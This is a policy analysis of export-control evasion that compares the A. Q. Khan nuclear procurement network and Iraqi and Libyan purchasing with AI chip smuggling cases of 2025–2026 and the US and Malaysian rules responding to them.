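Exportcontrols.info's *False End-User Statements* records that in the 1970s Pakistan described its centrifuge plant as a textile factory and put a spinning top on its stationery as the company logo. This was a plausible cover for buying inverters, which textile mills use, but it would have done little to explain an order for maraging steel. Over the years the programme also presented hundreds of Pakistani companies as end users, so a supplier that had grown suspicious of one might receive the next order under a name it had never seen.

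Janford Realtor, the Tampa company in one of the chip cases, presented itself as a property business, even in its name, while buying processors for data centres. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) describes the November 2025 indictment, which alleges that two of the four defendants owned and controlled Janford. Together with a third, they allegedly found customers in China and placed orders through Janford and another American company. Prosecutors say the group sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

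Any seller who looked up Janford should have wondered why an estate agent needed these chips. But prosecutors say the fourth defendant, who owned an Alabama distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's products, supplied chips to the others. If that is true, the seller best placed to notice the warning sign was part of the scheme, and a manufacturer further up the chain might have seen only a sale to an approved American distributor. The charges carry maximum sentences of 20 years for evading export controls, 10 for smuggling and 20 for each count of money laundering.

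A visit to the customer's address can reveal that the company is only a letterbox. It is less useful for judging a trading firm, which may have a small office and never handle the goods it sells. Customers can also mislead visitors. BIS listed Pegasus partly because the company had given false information during an official end-use check, and prosecutors allege that conspirators in the Super Micro case showed auditors dummy servers.

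### Stated use and quantity

Sellers commonly ask a customer to state in writing what the goods are for. The statement may be worth very little if the seller helps write it. In 1987 H+H Metalform, a German company, sold Iraq nine flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin-walled tubes. The machines were for military purposes, mostly making rocket casings. The company and its customer expected German officials to refuse a military export, so they agreed to say the machines were for milk and oil separators. They repeated this in every later application, according to exportcontrols.info, and Iraq supplied supporting information.

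H+H was less careful with an application for parts going to India, which gave their use as "separator parts". The attached drawings carried stamps that pointed to an engine division at the aircraft maker Hindustan Aeronautics, and one bore the name of the Prithvi, an Indian missile. The parts were for the missile's engine. German officials accepted the stated use, although reading the drawings would have shown them it was false.

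A senior Iraqi scientist visited US national laboratories, and Iraq used what he learned about current research topics to invent more convincing reasons for its purchases.

The size of an order can be harder to explain away, at least for AI servers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Atlanta charged three people with conspiring to send restricted servers to China through Thailand. Lucas (2026) reports in *‘Do Not Mention China’* that, according to the criminal complaint, the three began planning in May 2023 and named Thai companies as the supposed purchasers. They tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for China. If each of the 600 held eight chips and drew about 10 kilowatts, the customer would have needed a site with 6 megawatts of electricity, not counting cooling. A seller can ask where that site is and check the answer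 with its operator.

Investigators later obtained text messages about the attempted purchases. In June 2023 one defendant told another that "they just need more details about your company, customers, revenue, etc." The second replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier. The purchases seem to have fallen through by February 2024, but one defendant was still telling another after that not to mention anything about China. Nvidia and Super Micro alerted the authorities. When prosecutors announced the charges, one defendant was in custody awaiting trial and the other two had surrendered. All three are presumed innocent.

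At the time, a real Thai data centre could have bought the same servers without a licence. Whether the sale was legal therefore depended on who would end up with them, and the sellers apparently kept asking the buyers about the end user until they could no longer give good answers.

Checking quantities is less effective when the order is modest. The 400 A100s in the Janford case would have filled about 50 servers, which a university or a small cloud company might reasonably want. Quantity checks also do little to catch a customer who has a genuine data centre with enough power for the whole order but is buying for somebody else. In Khan's day, a maker of valves or steel tubes could have welcomed an order for several thousand without suspecting anything.

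### Payment and delivery

In a straightforward sale, the company that places the order also pays for the goods and receives them. Prosecutors in Los Angeles alleged in 2025 that ALX Solutions, a California company, shipped AI chips to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia while firms in Hong Kong and mainland China paid for them. A supplier selling to ALX would probably not have noticed this arrangement, because ALX, an American company, would have paid it. ALX's bank was better placed to see who was paying, but it would have needed the shipping records to know that the chips were going to different companies.

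A more careful network makes the payments match the paperwork. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Men Indicted for Operating an International Procurement Network* describes an alleged scheme around Business World, a front company in Rawalpindi. Prosecutors say that between September 2014 and October 2019 the five men bought American goods for two organisations on the Entity List, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and the Advanced Engineering Research Organization. BIS had linked the latter to cruise missiles and drones. The network's front companies allegedly posed as the purchasers, the end users and the source of the money, although the two listed organisations were paying. A seller who compared the order with the bank transfer could therefore have found the same company's name on both.

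Prosecutors counted 38 exports from 29 American companies, which filed export documents naming false recipients, but did not accuse any of the companies of complicity. If each export had one seller, at least 20 of the companies handled only a single order, so they had no pattern to notice. None of the five defendants was under arrest when prosecutors unsealed the indictment in January 2020. Khan had confessed almost 16 years earlier, and neither of the listed organisations was his laboratory. Evidently, Pakistan's other weapons buyers could use front companies in much the same way without him.

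The delivery address is the last thing to check, and a buyer can make it look harmless by giving one in the seller's country. A sale from one American company to another is not an export, so the seller needs no export licence or papers. If the buyer then ships the goods abroad without declaring them properly, the seller may never find out. Slebos's order for grooved steel tubes worked similarly within Europe, since the French company's customer was Dutch.

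*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the buyers in all four cases, including Janford's, got their chips legally from American suppliers and diverted them further down the supply chain. By the end of November 2026, prosecutors had charged eleven people in these cases, and two had pleaded guilty.

Even a seller who looks past the middleman may identify the wrong end user. In 1988 Muzhar Malik, a Pakistani middleman based in Britain, arranged to supply Iraq with 100 tonnes of maraging steel for centrifuges. The contract was with a Saudi company, and Malik ordered the steel from the Austrian firm Boehler. He had previously supplied at least 57 tonnes to Khan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. According to exportcontrols.info, a former senior member of the international inspection team in Iraq said Boehler believed Malik was acting for Pakistan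 again. Although Austrian law did not require a licence, Malik and Boehler officials appear to have tried to disguise the shipment by calling it "tool steel".

### The headquarters rule and the 50 per cent rule

Buyers can easily invent a stated use, so a rule based on ownership gives the seller something firmer to check. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS confirmed that advanced AI chips need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, regardless of where the buyer itself is located. A sale to the Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou company therefore needs a licence even if nobody has suspected the subsidiary of diverting anything.

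According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, exporters had been unsure whether this requirement still applied, because the abandoned worldwide licensing rule had absorbed it for the most powerful chips. Genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the rules could keep using chips they already had until further notice.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by persons in these countries. Sellers also have to find out whom a data centre serves because, as Morrison Foerster explain, remote use by Chinese companies requires a licence above 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s.

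The 50 per cent affiliates rule extends the restrictions on companies on the Entity List and some similar lists to any other company in which listed parties together own half or more, directly or through intermediaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule in September 2025 and suspended it for a year that November, after about six weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension with the US-China trade truce, so the rule's return may depend more on trade talks than on how well it would work.

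Suppose a listed Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a distributor in Singapore. The distributor needs a licence for advanced AI chips under the headquarters rule, whether or not the affiliates rule is in force. It may also want an American pressure gauge that normally needs no licence for Singapore. Under the affiliates rule, the parent's listing would apply to that purchase too. During the suspension it does not apply automatically, though a careful seller would still treat the parent as a warning sign. The suspension therefore matters more for the kind of ordinary industrial goods Khan's buyers bought than for AI chips.

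Companies disagreed about how much work the affiliates rule would cause. Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) quotes a senior vice president of Exiger who thought industry had seen the rule coming and would benefit from the clarity. Exiger sells supply-chain screening, so it stood to gain from the extra work. Joseph Hoefer, who represented technology companies at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, worried that American firms would be "tied up chasing ownership records". His objection is stronger for a small maker of gauges with thousands of customers than for a company selling servers at more than $200,000 each.

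Ownership rules also have gaps that more searching cannot close. The known link between Pegasus and Odyssey was that the same two individuals worked for both. If Pegasus held no shares in Odyssey, Pegasus's listing would not have extended to the new company even with the affiliates rule in force. Janford belonged to two people living in the United States, one of them an American citizen, and had no parent company in China.

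The headquarters rule covers only destinations abroad, so it doesn't apply to sales to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States. In November 2026 CBS News found that such companies had obtained Nvidia chips and some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The original sale in the United States needed no export licence. Before the November rule, a later shipment to Malaysia or Singapore might not have needed one either if the recipient was not a Chinese company.

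### Why sellers report or ignore suspicious orders

A seller who finds a warning sign has to decide whether to give up the sale. After the charges in the Thai case, an Nvidia spokesperson told the Daily Signal that the complaint "shows that our due diligence process works well". The process does seem to have worked in that case, where the order was large enough to attract attention. It is much harder to know how often it fails, because a sale that nobody questions does not produce a complaint.

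Refusing a customer costs a seller little when others are waiting to buy the same goods, as has often been the case for Nvidia. It costs more for a distributor that depends on a few large orders, and bad publicity may also hurt such a company less. Emerson reported the new Pakistani enquiry in 1980 after it had lost money on the earlier contract and attracted questions in parliament. Corporate penalties can also make a company more willing to refuse a sale if it thinks investigators are likely to find out.

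Iraqi buyers in the 1980s understood how a supplier's finances affected its willingness to ask questions. One of their tactics was to begin with lawful, profitable trade. An Iraqi centrifuge expert later described asking a supplier for a few samples and then a few more, while gauging how far the supplier would go. According to exportcontrols.info, a supplier that had come to depend on the business might find it hard to refuse a questionable order. Large sums were especially effective with small companies.

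Iraq's German supplier H+H Metalform had financial problems that made it reluctant to take on a big contract, so in July 1987 an Iraqi trading company secretly bought half of it. German prosecutors discovered this by accident in the early 1990s. In the meantime, H+H had been telling officials about milk separators on behalf of a customer that was also its co-owner.

People within a large company can also have conflicting aims. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro scheme began while the three defendants in the Thai case were still trying to buy servers. If both sets of allegations are right, Super Micro helped expose one group of smugglers while its co-founder, who has pleaded not guilty, was helping another.

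Bessent said that if Nvidia were a bank with the same compliance record, its regulator would already be inside the building and many of its executives would be gone. US banks are also legally required to report suspicious transactions, whereas a chip company that turns away a doubtful customer has no general duty to tell anyone. If it doesn't, the customer can take the same story to another seller.

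Nvidia stated in May 2026 that it had no chief compliance officer. Its senior executives managed compliance risks in their own areas, and a board committee supervised trade compliance along with other matters. On 17 November the company announced a new board committee for national security and export controls, which would meet at least quarterly and consult independent experts. According to Estrada, the compliance teams would report to this committee and to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress. Kress was also the finance chief, so she would receive the teams' warnings about customers while being responsible for the company's revenue figures.

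The arrangement changed again within two weeks. Jensen Huang had returned as chief executive, and on 30 November Nvidia said a new chief compliance officer would report to him and to the board. An earlier plan would have routed the role through a committee, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). A new chief security officer and a vice-president for global intelligence and national security will also report to Huang.

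Huang has said there is no evidence of chip diversion. But he had a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence, and the board brought him back before an independent panel had finished investigating reports that foreign intelligence had targeted him. The compliance officer may therefore have to examine sales in which the chief executive has both a personal and a commercial interest.

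Adrian Balfour, founder of the advisory firm Envorso, told Reuters that it is normal for compliance officers to report to both the chief executive and the board. He thinks the important thing is which of them can hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay. If Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, holds those powers, an officer who wants to turn away a large customer may have to risk their job. Nvidia did not respond when Reuters asked it to explain its new reporting lines.

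## Controlling trade through third countries

A manufacturer can question its customer and BIS can refuse a licence, but neither has much power over goods that have already reached another country. The exporting government then depends on local officials, who may have no law covering the goods and no particular reason to look for them.

Procurement networks look for places that combine several conditions. In a country without an export control law, a broker can re-export a centrifuge casing as freely as ordinary goods. A law makes little difference if customs officers cannot recognise controlled goods or have not been told to look for them. Free zones, usually next to a port or airport, let companies land goods, repack them and ship them out again without paying duty, often with little inspection. Heavy lawful trade provides cover because a port that handles thousands of containers a day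 can open only a few. Where a foreigner can register a company within days, a network can quickly replace a consignee that has attracted attention.

The host country's interests matter as much as its laws. Its ports and traders earn money from goods passing through, while any harm happens elsewhere. Ministers may be even less keen to enforce another government's rules. The US claims authority over American goods wherever they are, so a company that sends a restricted Nvidia server from Malaysia to China needs a BIS licence, like an exporter in California. But breaking the US rule is not automatically an offence in Malaysia.

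### Libya's suppliers, country by country

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, spent several years reconstructing Libya's dealings with Khan. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that a Libyan official met Khan in January 1984 but decided that centrifuges were beyond the country's industry. Around 1990 Libya paid for design information but considered it poor value. It returned to the network in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges of an early type, the L-1, and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two samples of a more advanced model, the L-2. Libya then ordered 5,000 L-2s, later increasing the order to 10,000, along with the piping, vacuum equipment and drive systems to run them.

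The network worked like a general contractor, placing the manufacturing with companies in different countries. The IAEA listed 13: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Korea, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Eight of these countries had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and accepted its control lists by the time of the L-2 order, so missing laws can explain only part of what happened.

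Much of the public detail comes from Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who organised many of the deliveries. American and British intelligence officers asked Malaysia for help in November 2003, and the country's Inspector General of Police (2004) published the findings, including Tahir's account, the following February. Tahir had an obvious interest in appearing as one middleman among many. The IAEA found Libya's statements about the L-2 order consistent with shipping and payment records, equipment tests and interviews with members of the network. This supports the outline of Tahir's account, but not everything he said about other people.

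**Dubai.** Tahir ran SMB Group, a family company that sold computers. He got to know Khan after winning contracts to supply air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. By his account, his first nuclear job came in 1994 or 1995, when he sent two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan through Dubai to Iran on an Iranian merchant ship. The buyers paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases.

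The paper trail for the Libyan contract changed in Dubai. Factories elsewhere shipped parts to Dubai companies, and their documents truthfully named Dubai as the destination. Tahir then arranged the onward shipment. The United Arab Emirates had no general law on exporting dual-use goods until 2007, so sending the parts on probably broke no Emirati export rule, although a false customs declaration might have been an offence.

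**Malaysia.** Tahir had planned in 2001 to make components in Turkey, but he changed his mind and took the order to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a workshop with about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. He presented the order as a job for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. It was worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million at the time), a small share of the more than $100 million that Libya reportedly paid in total.

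The Singapore subsidiary of a German company, Bikar Metal, sold SCOPE 300 tonnes of aluminium tubes and bars. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whom Tahir had recommended as a consultant, installed machine tools from Britain and France. The workshop made 14 types of component and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The police listed more than 25,000 of these components among the cargo seized from the *BBC China*. They included 2,208 casings, enough for about a fifth of the centrifuges Libya had ordered.

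Tinner's conduct might have worried a more suspicious employer. He took back the drawings whenever a component was finished and erased the copies on the workshop's computer. He said this was to protect trade secrets, and the staff believed him. He also had one consignment sent to a different Dubai company from the one named on the delivery note. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file.

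The Inspector General of Police found that SCOPE's managers had not known what the parts were for. Malaysia's nuclear licensing board concluded from photographs that the seized parts could belong to "many possible mechanical device or devices". Both findings should be treated with some caution. The prime minister, Abdullah Badawi, had publicly called the components "generic", and his son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company, according to Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply*.

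The aluminium was of ordinary grades, well below the strength at which the Nuclear Suppliers Group lists such alloys, so even a country with strict export controls would have let it through. The group's trigger list does cover finished casings and molecular pumps made for centrifuges, and a German workshop would have needed a licence to export them. But Malaysia did not belong to the group and had no general export control law, so SCOPE could ship the parts freely whether or not anyone recognised what they were for. Malaysia later detained Tahir under an internal security law that did not require a trial.

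**Turkey.** Tahir named two Turkish suppliers. One, a former Siemens employee, allegedly provided aluminium castings and a dynamo, and the other electrical cabinets and voltage regulators. The goods looked ordinary, and at least some of them went through Dubai. Turkey had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2000, so its officials, unlike Malaysia's, had a list they could use to check exports of centrifuge equipment. Even so, they might not have recognised these items from an invoice.

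The Turkish supplies also kept moving after the network was exposed. Tahir said he forwarded electrical equipment to Libya two weeks after the *BBC China* seizure. Business Recorder quotes an IAEA finding that another shipment of centrifuge components, from Turkey, reached Libya in March 2004. Libya, which had renounced its weapons programme by then, reported the delivery itself.

**South Africa.** Tradefin, a company south of Johannesburg, built the large system of pipes and valves that would have fed gas into Libya's centrifuges and removed it. This kind of pipework can pass for part of a chemical plant. South Africa had required permits for such exports since the 1990s, but the requirement did not lead officials to the workshop while the system was being built. Police found the system in September 2004, packed in 11 shipping containers, nine months after Libya had disclosed its purchases.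 Two men involved in the work later pleaded guilty. Tahir said that the network also tried, through a German engineer, to buy pipes in South Africa for a workshop in Libya, but the engineer failed to get them although Libya had already paid.

**Europe.** That workshop, Project Machine Shop 1001, was meant to make parts the network could not buy elsewhere. Its machines came from Spain and Italy. Tahir said a British businessman drew up the plans and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to use a lathe. A Swiss engineer, Tinner's father, allegedly prepared safety valves and other components and had them delivered through Dubai. All these European countries had export controls, but whether a seller broke them depended on the goods' specifications and on what the seller knew. The Malaysian police thought some of the suppliers did not know what their goods were really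 for.

**Pakistan.** Khan supplied the designs and some finished machines. He told Tahir that centrifuges and uranium hexafluoride had gone directly to Libya by air. Pakistan had formally restricted this trade since 1998. Rules issued in 2000 required a certificate from the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission for nuclear exports, but they exempted agencies under the defence ministry, and a trade official could waive them for any enterprise. Lin thinks Khan did not even use these loopholes, because nobody in government was supervising him.

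Libya received no rotating parts for its L-2 centrifuges, so it could not complete any of them. The rotor is the hardest part of a centrifuge to make and needs special materials. Small workshops in loosely regulated countries could make thousands of casings and flanges, but the network apparently had no similar way to get rotors.

### Resolution 1540 and the laws after Khan

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. It requires every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control related goods. These controls must cover transit, transshipment and re-export as well as exports, and states must check end users and punish violations. The requirements therefore apply to a country like the United Arab Emirates, which made few of the goods even though many passed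 through its ports.

The resolution requires "appropriate effective" controls but does not define them. It contains no common control list. The committee that monitors its implementation relies mainly on governments' own reports, so a state can submit a copy of its law without having anyone who knows how to apply it.

Pakistan's parliament acted quickly, passing an export control act in September 2004 with penalties of up to 14 years in prison and a fine of 5 million rupees, about $86,500 at the time. Lin writes that the act set up an oversight board and required exporters to keep records. The foreign minister said that it would not apply retroactively, so Khan could not be punished under it for his past exports.

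The United Arab Emirates took until 2007 to pass a federal law on dual-use exports. Malaysia took until 2010, more than six years after the police published their findings on SCOPE. Its Strategic Trade Act covers exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, and includes a catch-all control. Under such a law, an official could have stopped SCOPE's shipments, but only after learning what the company was making, and in 2003 that information came from American and British intelligence.

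By 2016 all but 17 of the 193 UN members had sent the committee at least one report. This is good evidence that governments took reporting seriously, but fairly weak evidence of what happens at their ports. The record in the Emirates is mixed. In 2010 the authorities said they had closed about 40 companies for breaking UN sanctions on Iran, which they could hardly have done in Khan's day. Yet 13 years after the new law, Odyssey could still replace Pegasus within two months as a supplier to Pakistan's nuclear programme. This trade was not necessarily illegal, because the goods may not have needed an Emirati licence and the American list is not binding there.

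Resolution 1540 does not cover AI chips, so the United States has to persuade or pressure each country separately.

### Servers through Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a technology company near Los Angeles. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), the indictment charges Lui with smuggling more than $300 million worth of restricted servers to China. Prosecutors allege, though no court has tested their claims, that from 2023 through 2024 Lui and others bought servers from American manufacturers, gave false papers about the end users, shipped the machines to countries including Malaysia and Singapore, and then had them sent on to China.

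The money allegedly came from the transit country too. IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge for moving goods rather than buying them, so these transfers might have worried a bank that knew the payers were shipping companies.

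The indictment details an order for 27 servers that Lui allegedly placed in January 2024 for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. The servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, a shipment that did not need a licence at the time. The packing list correctly showed that they contained chips needing a licence for China. In March an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official to say that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

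If prosecutors are right about the email, at least one Malaysian official was told in writing about a re-export to China more than two years before the arrest. Malaysia had no specific rule on American AI chips in March 2024, so the official may have seen no breach of local law to pursue. At the price per server in this order, the alleged scheme would have involved more than 1,000 servers.

The manufacturer's identity is not public. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, notes that Earthmade's website offered many servers based on Super Micro equipment and one from Dell, but these listings do not establish who made the servers in the indictment.

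Singapore has dealt with a similar trade as fraud. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with deceiving suppliers about who would use their servers. The machines came from Dell and Super Micro, and companies in Singapore had sent them on to Malaysia. The case fits Singapore's policy of enforcing export controls agreed by many countries but not those of a single foreign government, while objecting to companies that use Singapore to get round them. Charging fraud also simplifies the proof, because prosecutors have to show that the defendants lied to the seller but not that the servers ended up in China. But fraud requires a lie, so a reseller whose supplier never asked about the end user might not have committed it.

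An indictment in Keelung, Taiwan, concerns 130 AI servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China. At the price of Earthmade's January order, those 74 would be worth about $21 million. In the much larger Super Micro case, Kovar reports that the servers allegedly went from the United States through Taiwan to another company, which repackaged them before they continued to China.

### Malaysia's permit rule

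In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Evertiq's *Malaysia imposes trade permits for AI chips of US origin* (2025) reports that companies had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The trade ministry used the catch-all control in the Strategic Trade Act because the chips were not yet on Malaysia's own control list. Under this rule, forwarding the 27 servers to China without notice could have been a Malaysian offence as well as an American one.

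The rule applies to chips leaving or passing through Malaysia, but it does not give officials a register of the chips that come in and are supposed to stay. A smuggler can still evade the rule by declaring a server as something else when exporting it, and customs officers would have trouble noticing that the server was gone if they did not know it had been in the country.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked in parliament on 1 December 2026 how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He had asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers, which Malaysia would use to track shipments in a public registry.

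The two governments were each waiting for the other's records. In November, Johari had said that Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had illegally re-exported chips, and that accusers would have to produce the shipping manifests. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) quotes the minister as saying, "We cannot simply accuse." That standard is reasonable for a prosecution but a poor way to find smugglers, since Malaysia itself should have the manifests for goods leaving the country.

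Malaysia has since done more. On 19 November a deputy minister announced a review of AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, which customs and other enforcement agencies will assist (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The government is also investigating the local unit of Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. After the United States put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist in November, Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host these companies, lease them capacity or do other business with them.

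Malaysia has strong reasons to cooperate. Investors have put nearly $100 billion into its data centres since 2021, and many of those centres need American chips. But Malaysia also wants Chinese investment, which gives it some reason to keep its distance. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the government would accept American conditions on where US companies in Malaysia may export the chips they make there, but not conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market.

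### The five-country licence rule

By then the United States had stopped relying on Malaysia alone. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a BIS licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The Commerce Department said it chose these five countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will be diverted (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

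Before the change, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy 27 servers and BIS might never hear of the sale. Now officials can examine the buyer before the servers leave California. Morrison Foerster explains that the licence requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a distributor in Kuala Lumpur needs a licence to resell a server to another Malaysian company. Otherwise, a smuggler could use a respectable first buyer to obtain the licence and a front company to take the goods.

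The rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep filling its data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a licence. The rationale is that prosecutors can reach an American parent company, its executives and its bank accounts far more easily than those of a trading firm in Bangkok.

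However, an American address is a weak safeguard by itself. Earthmade, Janford and ALX Solutions were all based in the United States. The exemption would not automatically have covered their shipments, because none of them was the declared final user of the chips in Southeast Asia. But a network could try to set up an American parent for a Malaysian data-centre company, with somebody other than the real customer as the parent's owner. Officials would have to check who controls the parent as well as where its office is.

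The licence applications and exemption reports should also produce much of the list that Johari wants, since BIS will learn who is buying the chips, how many, and for which sites. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, but officials can release information if they judge that doing so is in the national interest. Sharing it with Malaysian customs would let each side check what the other cannot, because BIS knows what should have arrived and Malaysia can find out whether it left again.

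### Choosing by country

A country list lets BIS concentrate its limited staff on the places where it expects the most trouble. The abandoned worldwide scheme of January 2025 would have covered far more legitimate trade. A list also gives listed governments an incentive to act, since better policing might get their countries removed. Malaysia opened new investigations and issued new instructions within about two weeks of the rule's announcement, although it was also under pressure from the Megaspeed affair.

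BIS has not published much evidence for its choice. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country account of the risk. The rule also does not show how much diversion better enforcement of the old controls could have stopped. The public cases help explain the choice of Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but do little to explain Brazil. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), discusses the rule's limits on remote computing but does not mention the five countries. It adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Officials may have intelligence that they cannot publish, but a government that does not know why its country is on the list will find it hard to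 work out how to get it removed.

In July 2026, by contrast, the United States eased its chip controls on the United Arab Emirates, even though Dubai had been the centre of Khan's trade. The two governments had been negotiating for some time. In May 2025 they announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones to prevent diversion.

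Such a bargain makes some sense, because a few very large data centres with known operators are easier to inspect than hundreds of small buyers, and a government that has staked billions on American chips has a lot to lose from a smuggling scandal. But the same argument could apply to Malaysia, which has also attracted enormous investment and has had a permit rule since 2025. If investment or diplomatic ties influence these decisions more than the risk of diversion does, the resulting list will be a poor guide to where smugglers are working. Looser controls on exports to the Emirates could also help smugglers if they apply to Dubai's many ordinary trading companies as well as to large, closely watched sites.

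A bigger problem is that smugglers can change routes. Tahir switched his components order from Turkey to Malaysia before production began, and Slebos found a French company to finish his steel tubes after a former employer reported him. A chip broker has less to move, since selling finished servers through another country requires only a buyer, a warehouse and a freight agent there, not a new factory. Taiwan is not among the five countries, although the Keelung indictment and the Super Micro case both involve shipments through it.

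Moving to another country still has drawbacks for a smuggling network. It needs a country where a large order looks believable, and an order for several hundred servers attracts more attention in a place with few data centres. Such orders are less conspicuous in established markets such as Japan or Germany, but those countries have experienced customs services and export control agencies. The network would also have to find new brokers and teach them what to say to suppliers, and it might lose shipments while it learned.

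BIS would therefore need to watch for sudden changes in trade after November 2026. If orders from Malaysia fall while first-time buyers in a neighbouring country begin asking for the same servers, the rule has probably displaced some smuggling. Falling orders in all of these places would be more encouraging, though they could also mean honest customers had given up waiting for licences. To tell the difference, officials would have to know where previously sold servers are.

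## Checking that delivered goods stay where they were sent

BIS mostly finds out whether exported goods are still with the buyer by sending someone to look. Staff in Washington first choose which deliveries to check in these post-shipment verifications. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said BIS can draw on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' reports of their own violations, and the results of earlier checks. A very large order from a company that hardly existed a year before would be an obvious candidate for a check.

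An officer then arranges the visit. American officials have no police powers abroad, so they need the customer's consent and often the host government's. In China the commerce ministry arranges such visits and its officials attend them. The customer therefore normally has some notice, which gives it time to find its records or, if it is dishonest, to stage what the officer will see. If the customer refuses or cannot show the goods, BIS can put it on the Unverified List, which makes further purchases from the United States harder. Under a policy in place since October 2022, if a host government's obstruction delays a check for 60 days, BIS can start adding the customer to the Unverified List, and after another 60 days, to the Entity List.

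At the site, the officer compares the goods with the export papers, usually by model, quantity and serial number, and asks who uses them and for what. If the customer has sold any of the goods, the officer asks for the sales records. The officer then reports to Washington. A bad report can lead BIS to refuse later licences, list the company or open a criminal investigation.

BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in the mid-2020s to do this work, and one officer in Singapore covered most of Southeast Asia. Split among a dozen officers, the roughly 1,000 checks of 2021 would have been more than 80 each, though agents visiting from the United States do some of them. Those checks covered all dual-use products, not only chips. Nvidia and the server makers also inspect customers' sites, so the seller may visit a suspicious delivery before any official does.

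### The Super Micro case

The Super Micro prosecution has produced the most detailed public account of how such checks can fail, though it comes mainly from prosecutors and most of it remains an allegation. The contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun has pleaded guilty. The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office, is a fugitive.

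The Department of Justice's press release on the indictment, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, describes a Southeast Asian buyer that prosecutors identify only as Company-1. Liaw and Chang allegedly told its executives what to order. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Workers in the United States assembled many of them, and Super Micro shipped these to its own facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

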